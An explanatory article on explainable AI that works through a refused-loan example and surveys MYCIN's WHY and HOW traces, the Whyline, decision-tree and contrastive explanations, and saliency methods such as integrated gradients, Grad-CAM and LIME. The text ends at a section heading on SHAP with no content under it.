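# Explanations of AI decisions: how models and interfaces answer why, why not and what if

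## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and how does it reach the user?

An explanation of an AI decision is information about what led a system to its decision, or about what would have led it to a different one. It can be a sentence, a chart, a heatmap laid over an image or just a percentage. Research on building and testing such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It began with the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and grew again in the 2010s, when neural networks came into wide use and even their developers could not easily say how the networks arrived at an output. People usually want an explanation for a practical reason, such as when a customer wants to contest a refusal or a doctor has to decide whether to follow a recommendation.

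### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each application with this formula, with money in thousands:

z = 0.08 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job − 3.0

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability of approval between 0 and 1. The lender approves at 0.5 or more, so z must be at least 0. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. Income adds 2.4 to z, debt subtracts 1.2, time in the job adds 0.4 and the constant subtracts 3.0, which makes z −1.4. The probability is then about 0.20, so the lender refuses.

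Even a short formula needs explaining. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the coefficients of a linear model mean little to a user until someone says what they stand for and how they combine. The explanation needed also depends on who asks. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the audience by knowledge and purpose: customers know little about banking or modelling and want to understand or contest the outcome, bankers know banking but not the model, and auditors want to check fairness and compliance. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a software toolkit of explanation methods, describes a loan officer who checks a recommendation by looking up similar past applicants, and a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

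Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, collected such questions into a bank, building partly on an earlier list by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, and matched them with the methods able to answer them. For the refused loan the matching looks like this:

| Question | Who is likely to ask | Answer for this applicant | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse? | Applicant, officer | Income (+2.4) and job (+0.4) did not make up for debt (−1.2) and the constant (−3.0) | Why explanation, here a feature attribution: a score for each input's push on the output |
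| Why did it not approve? | Applicant, auditor | The score fell 1.4 short of the 0 that approval requires | Why-not, or contrastive, explanation |
| What if the applicant cleared the whole debt? | Applicant, officer | z rises to −0.2 and p to 0.45; still a refusal | What-if tool |
| How could the applicant get approval? | Applicant | An income of 47.5, or 9 years in the job, with the rest unchanged | Counterfactual explanation |
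| How sure is the system? | Officer, auditor | 0.80 for refusal, 0.20 for approval | Confidence figure |

"Why" and "why not" have nearly the same answer when a system has only two possible outcomes, but different answers when it chooses among many. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook chapter for product designers, gives the example of a plant app that explains that a leaf is not a maple because it lacks five points. This explanation would not tell the user why the app identified the plant as poison oak.

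The answers in the table also suggest different actions. Debt is the only input that lowered the score, so a reader of the "why" row would sensibly pay it off, but the lender would still refuse. More income would change the decision, even though income already counts in the applicant's favour. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an input can weigh heavily in a prediction without affecting the decision, and that a list of weights does not show which changes would reverse it.

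### Where an explanation is made

Some of the material for an explanation comes from the model itself. A neural network can supply gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes), activations (the intermediate values it computes) and probabilities, and a language model can also supply text. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) call this material evidence and argue that it becomes an explanation only when an interpretation gives it a meaning. Correct evidence can still be misinterpreted. In the lender's model, the gradient of p with respect to income is about 0.013 for this applicant, so another thousand of income raises the probability by roughly 1.3 percentage points. Someone who reads that as a fixed rate will predict a probability of 0.42 if income rises by 17.5 thousand to 47.5 thousand.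 The true figure is 0.5, because the logistic curve steepens towards its middle.

The model's output then goes to the decision module, the software that turns it into a decision. Here the lender applies its threshold of 0.5. Many systems do more than apply a threshold. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe lenders that combine a probability of default with costs and expected profit, so that a risky borrower may get a loan if the interest rate is high enough. A lender with a threshold of 0.15 would approve the applicant this lender refuses, even though the score and gradients are the same. If the decision module also had a rule refusing anyone with under three years in their present job, an explanation of such a refusal computed from the model alone would accurately describe a score that had no bearing on the outcome. Searches over inputs also belong at this stage. In these searches, software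 changes an input, runs the system again and records whether the decision changes. Each run has to include the threshold and the rules as well as the model, or the search will report approvals that the lender won't give.

The interface then adds wording and colour and selects what to show. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) describes a prototype that inferred from phone sensors whether a person was free to talk. For its explanations, Lim and Dey cut the number of reasons, left out the most technical sound features, renamed "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and rescaled values to ranges such as 0 to 100. They accepted that this might make the explanations less complete. Pictures involve the same kind of choice. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compares three ways to draw one set of importance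 scores over an image. A mask marks only the pixels above a cutoff, contour lines show a handful of levels, and a heatmap gives every score its own shade.

In *Explanation User Interfaces*, a literature review, Cappuccio (2025) complains that developers often treat presentation as secondary. Some accounts give the decision module even less attention. According to *Fiper* (2024), the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, divided the problem into an explainable model, an explanation interface and the psychology of the user. That scheme has no separate place for the threshold or the three-year rule, although either can decide the applicant's case.

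### A confidence figure on its way to the screen

The lender's officer sees the word "High" beside the refusal. That word is derived from three numbers about the applicant. The model's first step combines them into a score, z, which loses much of the information. Another applicant with an income of 20, no debt and no time in the job also scores −1.4, so the score doesn't distinguish the two applicants. The logistic function then converts z to p without losing anything, since z can be calculated from p. Rounding 0.198 to 0.20 loses very little.

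The decision module discards more information. It compares p with 0.5 and outputs "refuse", whether p is 0.49 or 0.02. To attach a confidence to the refusal, the software subtracts p, here 0.20, from 1 and gets 0.80. This is the probability that the model gives to refusal, but people can easily mistake it for a forecast of default or for the chance that refusing was the right decision. It would serve as the latter only if the system were calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched the share of its answers that are correct. The subtraction also stops making sense if the lender changes the threshold. A lender that approves only at 0.9 or above would refuse an applicant at 0.85, and the same software would report that refusal with a confidence of 0.15.

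The interface then turns 0.80 into a word. Google PAIR describes displays that sort confidence into High, Medium and Low, and notes that the product team sets the cutoffs. This refusal is "High" if the cutoff for that label is 0.75, but "Medium" if it is 0.85. The officer sees neither the number nor the cutoff. The label may also omit what the number was a probability of, and a high score does not favour the applicant at every lender. In the bank scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked legal experts about explanations under European data protection law, the model predicts risk and the bank grants credit *below* 0.5, so an applicant who scores 0.20 is approved.

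Some of this loss is deliberate and reasonable. Google PAIR asks what a user would do differently at 87% than at 85.8%, and Apple advises app developers to replace ranges of confidence values with phrases such as "high chance". Apple also says developers should first verify that the values correspond to the quality of the results, and should not convey confidence if they can't tell. It recommends a threshold below which a feature offers no suggestion, so the user never learns that there was a doubtful one.

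When a language model writes "80%" in its answer, it generates the figure digit by digit, assigning a probability to every digit it might write at each position. It may have given "8" only a slightly higher probability than "6". *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that software that keeps only the chosen digit discards those probabilities.

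### Three conditions for inspecting a decision

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output, and is also called correctness or fidelity, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. If the lender writes to the applicant that a short credit history led to the refusal, the reason is plausible but not at all faithful, because the formula contains no such input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case of all.

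People cannot tell that an explanation is unfaithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. They also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any account shorter than the computation leaves something out. A complete account of the lender's formula fits on one line. No one has a complete account of a large network to compare an explanation against, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

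An explanation lets someone inspect a decision only if it is true of the model (and of the decision module, if that determined the outcome), the display keeps it accurate, and the person understands it and acts on it. Baer and colleagues describe two links, from model to explanation and from explanation to human understanding. The display is a separate condition here because it can mislead even when the explanation is true. For example, the lender's screen might show only the input with the largest negative contribution. "Debt: −1.2" is correct, but showing it alone suggests that debt decided the case.

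A reader can misread an explanation even when the display is complete. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) calls an explanation "leaky" when it hides details that a person needs to read it correctly. A chart with income in green and debt in red is leaky because it doesn't show where the threshold lies. The applicant has to guess what a change would do, and may not notice that they are guessing.

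Pinto and Paquette hold that a useful explanation must be intelligible as well as faithful, which seems right. Their further claim that it must be plausible to be intelligible is harder to accept. Suppose the lender had fitted its model badly and the weight on years in the job had come out at −0.20. A faithful explanation would show that long service counted against the applicant. That explanation would be implausible but very useful to an auditor. Pinto and Paquette themselves treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a fault in the model.

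### Measuring what an explanation did for its reader

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines forward simulation as a test of understanding in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a loan officer who has studied explanations of past refusals might get a new file with an income of 45, a debt of 5 and 4 years in the job. The model approves this application (z = 0.9, p = 0.71), so "approve" is the right answer even if the officer thinks the loan is a mistake. The test needs a baseline, because if the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, someone who always answers "refuse" scores 90%. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore measures people's accuracy before and after they see explanations. It also uses counterfactual simulation,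 in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

A good score suggests that every step from model to reader worked, though Pinto and Paquette warn that if the model is simple enough, people can succeed by applying its parameters mechanically, without knowing what the model is for. A poor score is harder to use because the score alone doesn't show whether the explanation was false, the display garbled it, or the reader misunderstood it.

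Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition. The person answers before seeing the advice, and overrelies only if they then change a correct answer to a wrong one. Someone who would have made the same mistake unaided counts as overrelying under the broad definition but not under the strict one.

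The rate at which people agree with a system is a poor substitute for either count. Suppose a system gets 20 of 100 files wrong. An officer who accepts every recommendation overrelies on all 20. An officer who overrides a random fifth of the recommendations overrelies on about 16, but also rejects about 16 of the 80 correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

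Better decisions do not prove that an explanation was faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

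## How does a system answer "why" and "why not"?

The refused loan applicant can get a one-line answer because the lender's whole formula fits on one line. Larger systems can answer almost as directly if, like the expert systems of the 1970s, they decide in steps that a person would accept as reasons and keep a record of those steps.

### Reading the rules back

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built to advise doctors on infections, used rules supplied by medical experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, or "coccus", then it is Neisseria with a certainty of 0.8. The program reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that conclude something about identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked the facts to check a condition, it made finding them a new goal and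 used other rules or asked the doctor.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the history tree, the record that MYCIN kept of this process. Each node holds a goal and the rules that the program used to try to reach it. If a rule failed, the node also holds the reason.

In one example, the doctor types WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program goes one level up the tree to the goal of determining the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, which links the question to that goal. The printout separates the conditions already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) from the one still open, which is that the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital. A second WHY climbs another level and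 shows that the category helps determine the organism's identity. HOW goes down the tree instead. If the doctor asks how the program established the organism's relation to oxygen, it cites Rule 027. If the doctor asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

This WHY explains why the program asked something. A separate component of MYCIN answered typed questions about its conclusions, including why-not questions such as why it had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, the program retrieved every rule that could have concluded "streptococcus", in this case only Rule 033, and looked up what had stopped it. Rule 033 requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already determined that this one was not round. If the doctor asked why it was not round, the program replied that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape. Later systems do much the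 same, finding the ways the other outcome could have come about and reporting what blocked them.

The commands began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group noticed that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, and added HOW and the history tree, in his work on TEIRESIAS, a set of tools for explaining and extending MYCIN that is sometimes mistaken for its successor.

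*Explanation* (1980), a manuscript chapter on TEIRESIAS, puts accuracy ahead of comprehensibility and describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. A doctor could shorten an answer by typing WHY 4, which climbed four tenths of the way to the top of the tree in one step. TEIRESIAS measured the distance covered by a rule as −log of its certainty, so a rule that states a definition, with a certainty of 1, adds no distance. The chapter acknowledges that this measure is crude, because it treats a rule the doctor has known for years the same as a new one.

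A faithful trace could still leave out what the doctor needed. One rule says that a certain kind of organism may be pseudomonas if the patient caught it in hospital. The reason is that such bacteria are common in hospitals, but the experts had not put that fact into the system, so TEIRESIAS could only repeat the rule when asked why it was true. It also had little access to how drugs were chosen, because much of that process ran in ordinary program code outside the rules. An explanation of the lender's model that ignores the decision module has the same gap.

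The word "why" was also ambiguous. TEIRESIAS printed its interpretation of each WHY before answering, because the doctor might have meant "why did you ask about that instead of something else?", which the system could not answer. MYCIN's developers later found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

### Choosing the question from a menu

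Programmers face the same puzzle as MYCIN's doctors when their own software doesn't do what they expect. Ko and Myers (2004) watched people program in Alice, a system for making interactive 3D worlds, and report in *Designing the Whyline* that 68% of the programmers' questions were about why something *didn't* happen. Half of all errors came from false assumptions made while fixing earlier errors. A debugger does little to prevent such errors if it relies on the programmer to guess the cause.

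The Whyline avoids the ambiguity of typed questions by offering a menu. It analyses the code to find everything the program could have done to each object, and lists those possibilities under "why did" and "why didn't". In the paper's example, a programmer called Ellen is building a Pac-Man game and expects Pac to shrink when the ghost touches him. He doesn't, so Ellen picks "why didn't Pac resize" from the menu. The Whyline finds the instruction that would have resized Pac, works out which test kept the program from reaching it, and traces the values in that test back to the events that set them. It draws the result as a timeline. Ellen sees that her assumption was wrong and the code was correct, because Pac had already eaten the big dot, which switches off the ghost's chase.

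Besides tracing a chain of events, the Whyline can answer a "why not" question by reporting that the action did happen but had no visible effect, or that it could never have happened, for example because nothing in the code triggers it. To establish that an action could never have happened, the tool has to examine the code that did not run as well as the trace of the run.

Ko and Myers compared six debugging problems that came up both in sessions with the Whyline and in an earlier study without it. People debugged these problems an average of 7.8 times faster with the Whyline. In 90 minutes, they completed an average of 3.2 of six tasks with the tool and 2.25 without it. These effects are large, but only five people used the tool and four worked without it. The two groups also belonged to separate studies, and the researchers kept improving the Whyline between sessions. The results are good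 evidence that the approach can work, but the 7.8 shouldn't be treated as a reliable estimate of how much faster it makes debugging.

Myers, Weitzman and colleagues (2006), in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, extended why and why not questions to people who don't program. Applications such as Microsoft Word change things automatically, and the setting responsible may be hard to find. Their framework, Crystal, lets a user point at an object or a blank space and choose from a list of questions about it. The user can also pick a recent action from a chronological list and ask about that. Myers and colleagues used Crystal to build parts of a text editor, and a user test suggested that people liked the explanations and found them helpful.

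### Four answers from one decision tree

The programs so far ran on instructions that people had written. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests that an algorithm learns from data, and it can be read in the same way. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) generated four kinds of explanation from such trees and tested them on a system that judges from body temperature, heart rate and pace whether someone is exercising. One of its rules involves a body temperature of at most 5 and a pace of at most 3, on arbitrary scales. The following small tree, made up around that rule, shows how the answers come about:

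| Path through the tree | Decision |
|---|---|
| Body temperature at most 5, pace at most 3 | Not exercising |
| Body temperature at most 5, pace above 3 | Exercising |
| Body temperature above 5, heart rate at most 6 | Not exercising |
| Body temperature above 5, heart rate above 6 | Exercising |

Suppose the readings are a temperature of 4, a heart rate of 5 and a pace of 2. The system decides "not exercising".

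To answer *why*, the software follows the person's readings from the top of the tree to the decision and lists the tests along the way: body temperature is at most 5 and pace is at most 3. Heart rate is not listed because no test on this path uses it.

To answer *why not*, the software needs the two paths that end in "exercising". The first fails only on pace, while the second fails on both temperature and heart rate. If the software picks the path with the fewest failures, it answers that the pace is not above 3. That choice is a convention, and it can produce a tie. With a heart rate of 7 instead of 5, each path would fail on one condition, and "your pace is too low" and "your temperature is too low" would be equally good answers.

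The software needs no readings to answer *how to*. It lists every path to the requested outcome, so the answer for "exercising" is the second and fourth rows of the table. For *what if*, the user supplies new readings and the software runs the tree on them. A pace of 4 gives "exercising", but the user gets no reason for it.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami's second experiment compared these explanations. Participants learned about the exercise system with one of the four kinds of explanation or with none, and then answered questions that tested their understanding. Participants who got "why" explanations understood the system better than those who got "why not" explanations. Those who got the what-if tool understood it no better than those who got no explanation.

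These differences may come from how the algorithms work. A why explanation shows a complete path through the tree, so a person who sees a few examples has seen most of it. The why-not explanation in the example above mentions only pace, so a reader could easily conclude that pace alone decides the outcome. They would have to combine several such answers to discover how temperature matters. The what-if tool only produces more examples of inputs and outputs, without giving a rule. People without explanations see such examples too. They are informative only if the user chooses the inputs well, say by holding temperature still and raising the pace one step at a time, and many people won't think to do that.

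The ranking may not carry over to bigger systems. With three inputs, a why explanation is short enough to remember. A tree that applies twenty tests before deciding would produce a why explanation with up to twenty conditions, while a why-not explanation might still name only one or two, so the ranking could well reverse. The experiment also measured whether people had learned how the system works, not whether they could catch it making a mistake.

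Lim and Dey went on to build the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that lets developers produce such explanations for other kinds of model too. One of these is the naive Bayes classifier, which has no path to follow. It starts from how common each outcome is and lets each input shift the odds independently:

log odds of exercising = log [P(exercising) / P(not exercising)] + the sum over inputs of log [P(reading | exercising) / P(reading | not exercising)]

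Each term is a weight of evidence for or against. Suppose that, in natural logarithms, the starting odds contribute −0.85, a low pace −1.39, a low temperature −0.69 and a high heart rate +1.10. The total is −1.83, which gives a probability of exercising of about 0.14. The software can still answer "why" by listing the terms, and "why not" by pointing to the negative ones. But no single condition blocked the other outcome, since even without the low pace the total would be −0.44 and the decision would be the same. The explanation is therefore a feature attribution, with the same weakness as in the loan example.

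### "Why this?" usually means "why this rather than that?"

Every why-not answer needs a named alternative. In MYCIN the doctor typed it, in the Whyline the programmer picked it from a menu, and in the exercise system there was only one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by philosophers and psychologists who argue that ordinary why-questions also need an alternative, even if the person asking leaves it out. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the *fact* and the unspoken alternative the *foil*. Tim Miller's review of the social sciences concluded that the explanations people ask for and give are mostly contrastive, meaning that they explain the difference between the fact and the foil.

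What counts as a good answer depends on the foil, the alternative the person had in mind. Suppose a system recommends medication A to a doctor. If the doctor was considering medication B, the relevant reason may be that B interacts badly with the patient's other drugs. If the doctor expected no medication at all, that reason is true but useless, and the answer should address the severity of the illness. Someone who asks "why A?" and receives a list of everything in A's favour has to search it for the reason that separates A from the option they were considering.

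People who ask "why?" usually have a particular alternative in mind, but the question doesn't reveal it, which makes it hard for software to answer. In its strong form, Lipton's account holds that every why-question has such an alternative, or foil. Designers probably don't need this stronger claim. An auditor who wants to know everything that went into a refusal is asking for the complete list, and could be said to have a foil only in the thin sense of "rather than not refusing".

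Many methods avoid this problem by taking the foil from the model, for example by choosing the outcome that requires the smallest change. The rule of fewest failures in the exercise tree is similar. Buçinca and colleagues object that the model's runner-up may not be what a person expected. An image classifier's top two candidates might both be breeds of terrier, while its user wonders why the answer wasn't "cat". A program can ask users for their own answer first, but people tend to dislike receiving advice after they have committed to an answer.

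They also distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which a later section covers. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the decision, whereas a contrastive one compares two outcomes for the same input. When only two outcomes are possible, as with the loan, the difference largely disappears.

### Predicting what the user would have said

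Buçinca and colleagues solve this by predicting the foil. Their system recommends one of seven exercises for a fictional person. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The system recommends pilates. It also predicts that many people would choose resistance training, and explains that resistance training may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

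This method uses two models with the same form. Each rates how well an exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The researchers fitted the weights of the *expert model* to the choices of a specialist in human movement, and those of the *human model* to the choices of ordinary people who had no help. The foil is the exercise that scores highest under the human model, excluding the one the system recommends.

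For each dimension, the software then takes the recommended exercise's contribution to the score, calculated with the expert weights, and subtracts the foil's contribution. In a made-up example, pilates earns 2.0 for flexibility, 0.8 for muscle and 1.0 for being indoors, while resistance training earns 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0. The differences are +1.5, −0.4 and 0, so flexibility favours pilates and muscle favours resistance training. Being indoors is a reason to recommend pilates, but the software leaves it out because both exercises score the same on it. Finally, the language model GPT-4 turns the remaining dimensions into sentences and adds everyday knowledge, such as that pilates involves stretching.

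In the experiment, each participant first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 more under one of five conditions, and then for another five without help. The last five measured what they had learned. The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for analysis. They fixed the system's recommendations so that 10 of the 14 (71.4%) were right. The figures below allow for how well participants did at the start.

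| Condition | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the advice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation of the recommendation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice learned significantly more than people who saw an ordinary explanation. While they had the system's help, they were about as accurate, at 56% against 58%. The evidence that the prediction mattered is weaker, since its advantage over a random foil was six percentage points, with a p-value of 0.09. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the random exercises were often sensible options in this task, which seems plausible. Their model also predicted an average person's choice, and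 people's choices varied a lot.

Participants did not learn significantly more or less when the system contrasted its advice with their actual choice than when it contrasted it with a guess. This is odd, since the actual choice is the perfect foil. However, participants felt less competent and less free when the system criticised an answer they had already given.

Some of the gain in learning may come from the information GPT-4 received, rather than from the mention of an alternative. For the contrastive explanations, GPT-4 received the dimensions on which the recommended exercise was better. For the ordinary explanations, it received only the recommendation and the general list of dimensions, and had to come up with the reasons itself.

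Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. Part of the 58% comes from how the researchers made the system err. When it erred, it recommended the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest, which some people would have chosen anyway, so the figure counts as overreliance only in the broad sense. The advice still did harm, since people with the system's help were right on 14% of the questions it got wrong, against 29% for people without it.

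The explanations could hardly have warned participants when a recommendation was wrong. In those cases the foil was another wrong exercise, and a less popular one, so participants read why one wrong exercise was better than another, with no mention of the right one. A contrastive explanation helps people see an error only if the foil is, or at least suggests, the correct answer. Buçinca and colleagues propose using such explanations when the system is confident, and note that they tested only one task, with online workers, over a short period.

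### Why a neural network has no short trace

All of these methods depend on steps or quantities that already have names. MYCIN's conditions were about stains and shapes, and the exercise recommender added up scores for flexibility and muscle. *Explanation* raised this limitation in 1980. Its approach assumed that replaying a program's actions would explain them, but the chapter doubted that this could work for programs that mainly do arithmetic. It gave the example of a complicated electrical circuit, where replaying the calculations would teach a viewer little physics.

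Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. A very small network with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output performs 20,100 multiplications for each decision, and large networks perform billions. Software can record all of them to produce a perfectly faithful trace, but almost no one could learn anything from reading it.

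A list of a neural network's steps would be hard to shorten and interpret, as well as long. MYCIN's answers were short because most rules didn't apply to a given patient, and a decision tree follows only one path. In an ordinary neural network, most units usually contribute something to every output, so the software can't print a small set of steps and leave out the rest. The units also don't come with meanings, because training sets the weights to make the outputs accurate and doesn't require any unit to stand for "gram-negative" or "low pace".

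The subtraction used in the pilates example also works on a network that chooses among several outcomes. The score for each outcome is a weighted sum of the last layer's values, so software can subtract the score for "maple" from the score for "poison oak" and list what each unit contributed to the difference. But the list would contain entries such as "unit 61 added 0.8" and "unit 212 took away 0.3", which don't tell a user what the units represent. A language model can produce a fluent reason when a user asks for one, but that reason is newly generated text, not a record of the calculation. For networks that classify images, the most common approach has been to leave the intermediate steps unexplained and trace the output back to the input image, which a person can look at.

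## How are saliency maps and feature scores computed, and do they describe the model?

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affected a network's output. The numbers behind the colours are called a feature attribution, and the same methods can score the words of a text or the entries on a loan application. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and five of the best known are described here. They measure different things, although their heatmaps can look much alike.

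### The input gradient

In a linear model, an input's weight shows how strongly it affects the output. A deep network has no such weights for its pixels, but for very small changes to one particular image it behaves almost like a linear model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of that local model as a saliency map:

w_i = ∂S/∂x_i, calculated at the image in question

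Here S is the network's score for a class such as "cat", and x_i is the value of one colour in one pixel. The method needs access to the network's gradients, which can all be computed in a single backward pass. For each pixel, the software keeps the largest absolute gradient among red, green and blue.

The resulting number measures how fast the score would change if this pixel changed very slightly. The absolute value removes the sign, so the number doesn't show whether the score would go up or down.

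A pixel can also matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

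### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues fix this by choosing a reference input r, which they call a baseline, and averaging the gradients on the way from the reference to the actual input:

score_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at the point r + α(x − r), for α from 0 to 1

In the example, with r = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general the scores add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. The method needs gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. Each score measures how much of the difference from the reference output belongs to that input if all the inputs move from the reference together.

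For images, the reference is usually a black picture. A black pixel then has x_i = r_i and scores zero, no matter how much the network relies on it. If a classifier recognises pandas partly by their black ears, the ears will stay uncoloured in the saliency map.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector in the last such layer produces a feature map, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Some networks then apply global average pooling, meaning that they average each feature map down to one number. A weighted sum of these averages, plus a constant b, gives the score for a class. If A_k(i,j) is the value of feature map k at position (i,j), w_k is its weight for the class and Z is the number of positions, the score is:

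S = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

The order of the two sums doesn't affect the total, so the same score can also be written as:

S = b + (1/Z) Σ_ij M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j)

M is the class activation map, and its average is exactly the class score minus b. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues enlarged the map to the size of the image and drew it as a heatmap in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015).

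Suppose the grid has only four positions. A feature map for ears holds the values 3, 1, 0, 0 and has a weight of 2 for "cat", while a feature map for wheels holds 0, 0, 1, 3 and has a weight of −1. Both maps average 1, so the score is 2 − 1 + b = 1 + b. The class activation map is 6, 2, −1, −3, which also averages 1.

The map therefore rearranges the score and can't serve as independent evidence for it, as Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* If the network mistakes a fox for a cat because of its ears, the score for "cat" will be high and the ears will light up, just as they would for a real cat. The map does add the location of the evidence, but only approximately. Each position in the last layer usually responds to a large area of the original image, so a bright patch does not mean that only the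 pixels beneath it mattered.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to convolutional networks that don't end in global average pooling. Their method replaces the weight w_k with an average gradient:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A_k(i,j)

Grad-CAM(i,j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i,j))

Grad-CAM needs the feature maps and the gradients of the class score with respect to them. Its values show where the network found patterns that push the class's score up. In a network that ends in global average pooling, every gradient equals w_k/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by Z, without its negative values. In the example, the ears remain and the wheels disappear. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they probably belong to other objects, but this means a viewer can't see what counted against "cat".

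### LIME

LIME needs only the ability to run the model and read its output, so it also works on models that have no gradients. It could equally explain a whole system, including the decision module. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. To explain how a model classified a text, the software makes many copies of it with random words removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a small linear formula g that predicts the model's outputs from which words are present, choosing the weights that minimise:

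Σ over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes a copy count for less the greater its distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly the factor falls with distance. The formula may use only a fixed number of words. For images, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. A LIME weight estimates how much the presence of a piece adds to the output among inputs similar to the original.

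Such weights can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. In one explanation, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would be useless elsewhere, and its test accuracy did not reveal this.

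Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia, greying out patches won't reveal the reason, since the colour is everywhere. If the model is very irregular even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it well, but the software can measure and report how good the fit is.

### SHAP and the refused loan

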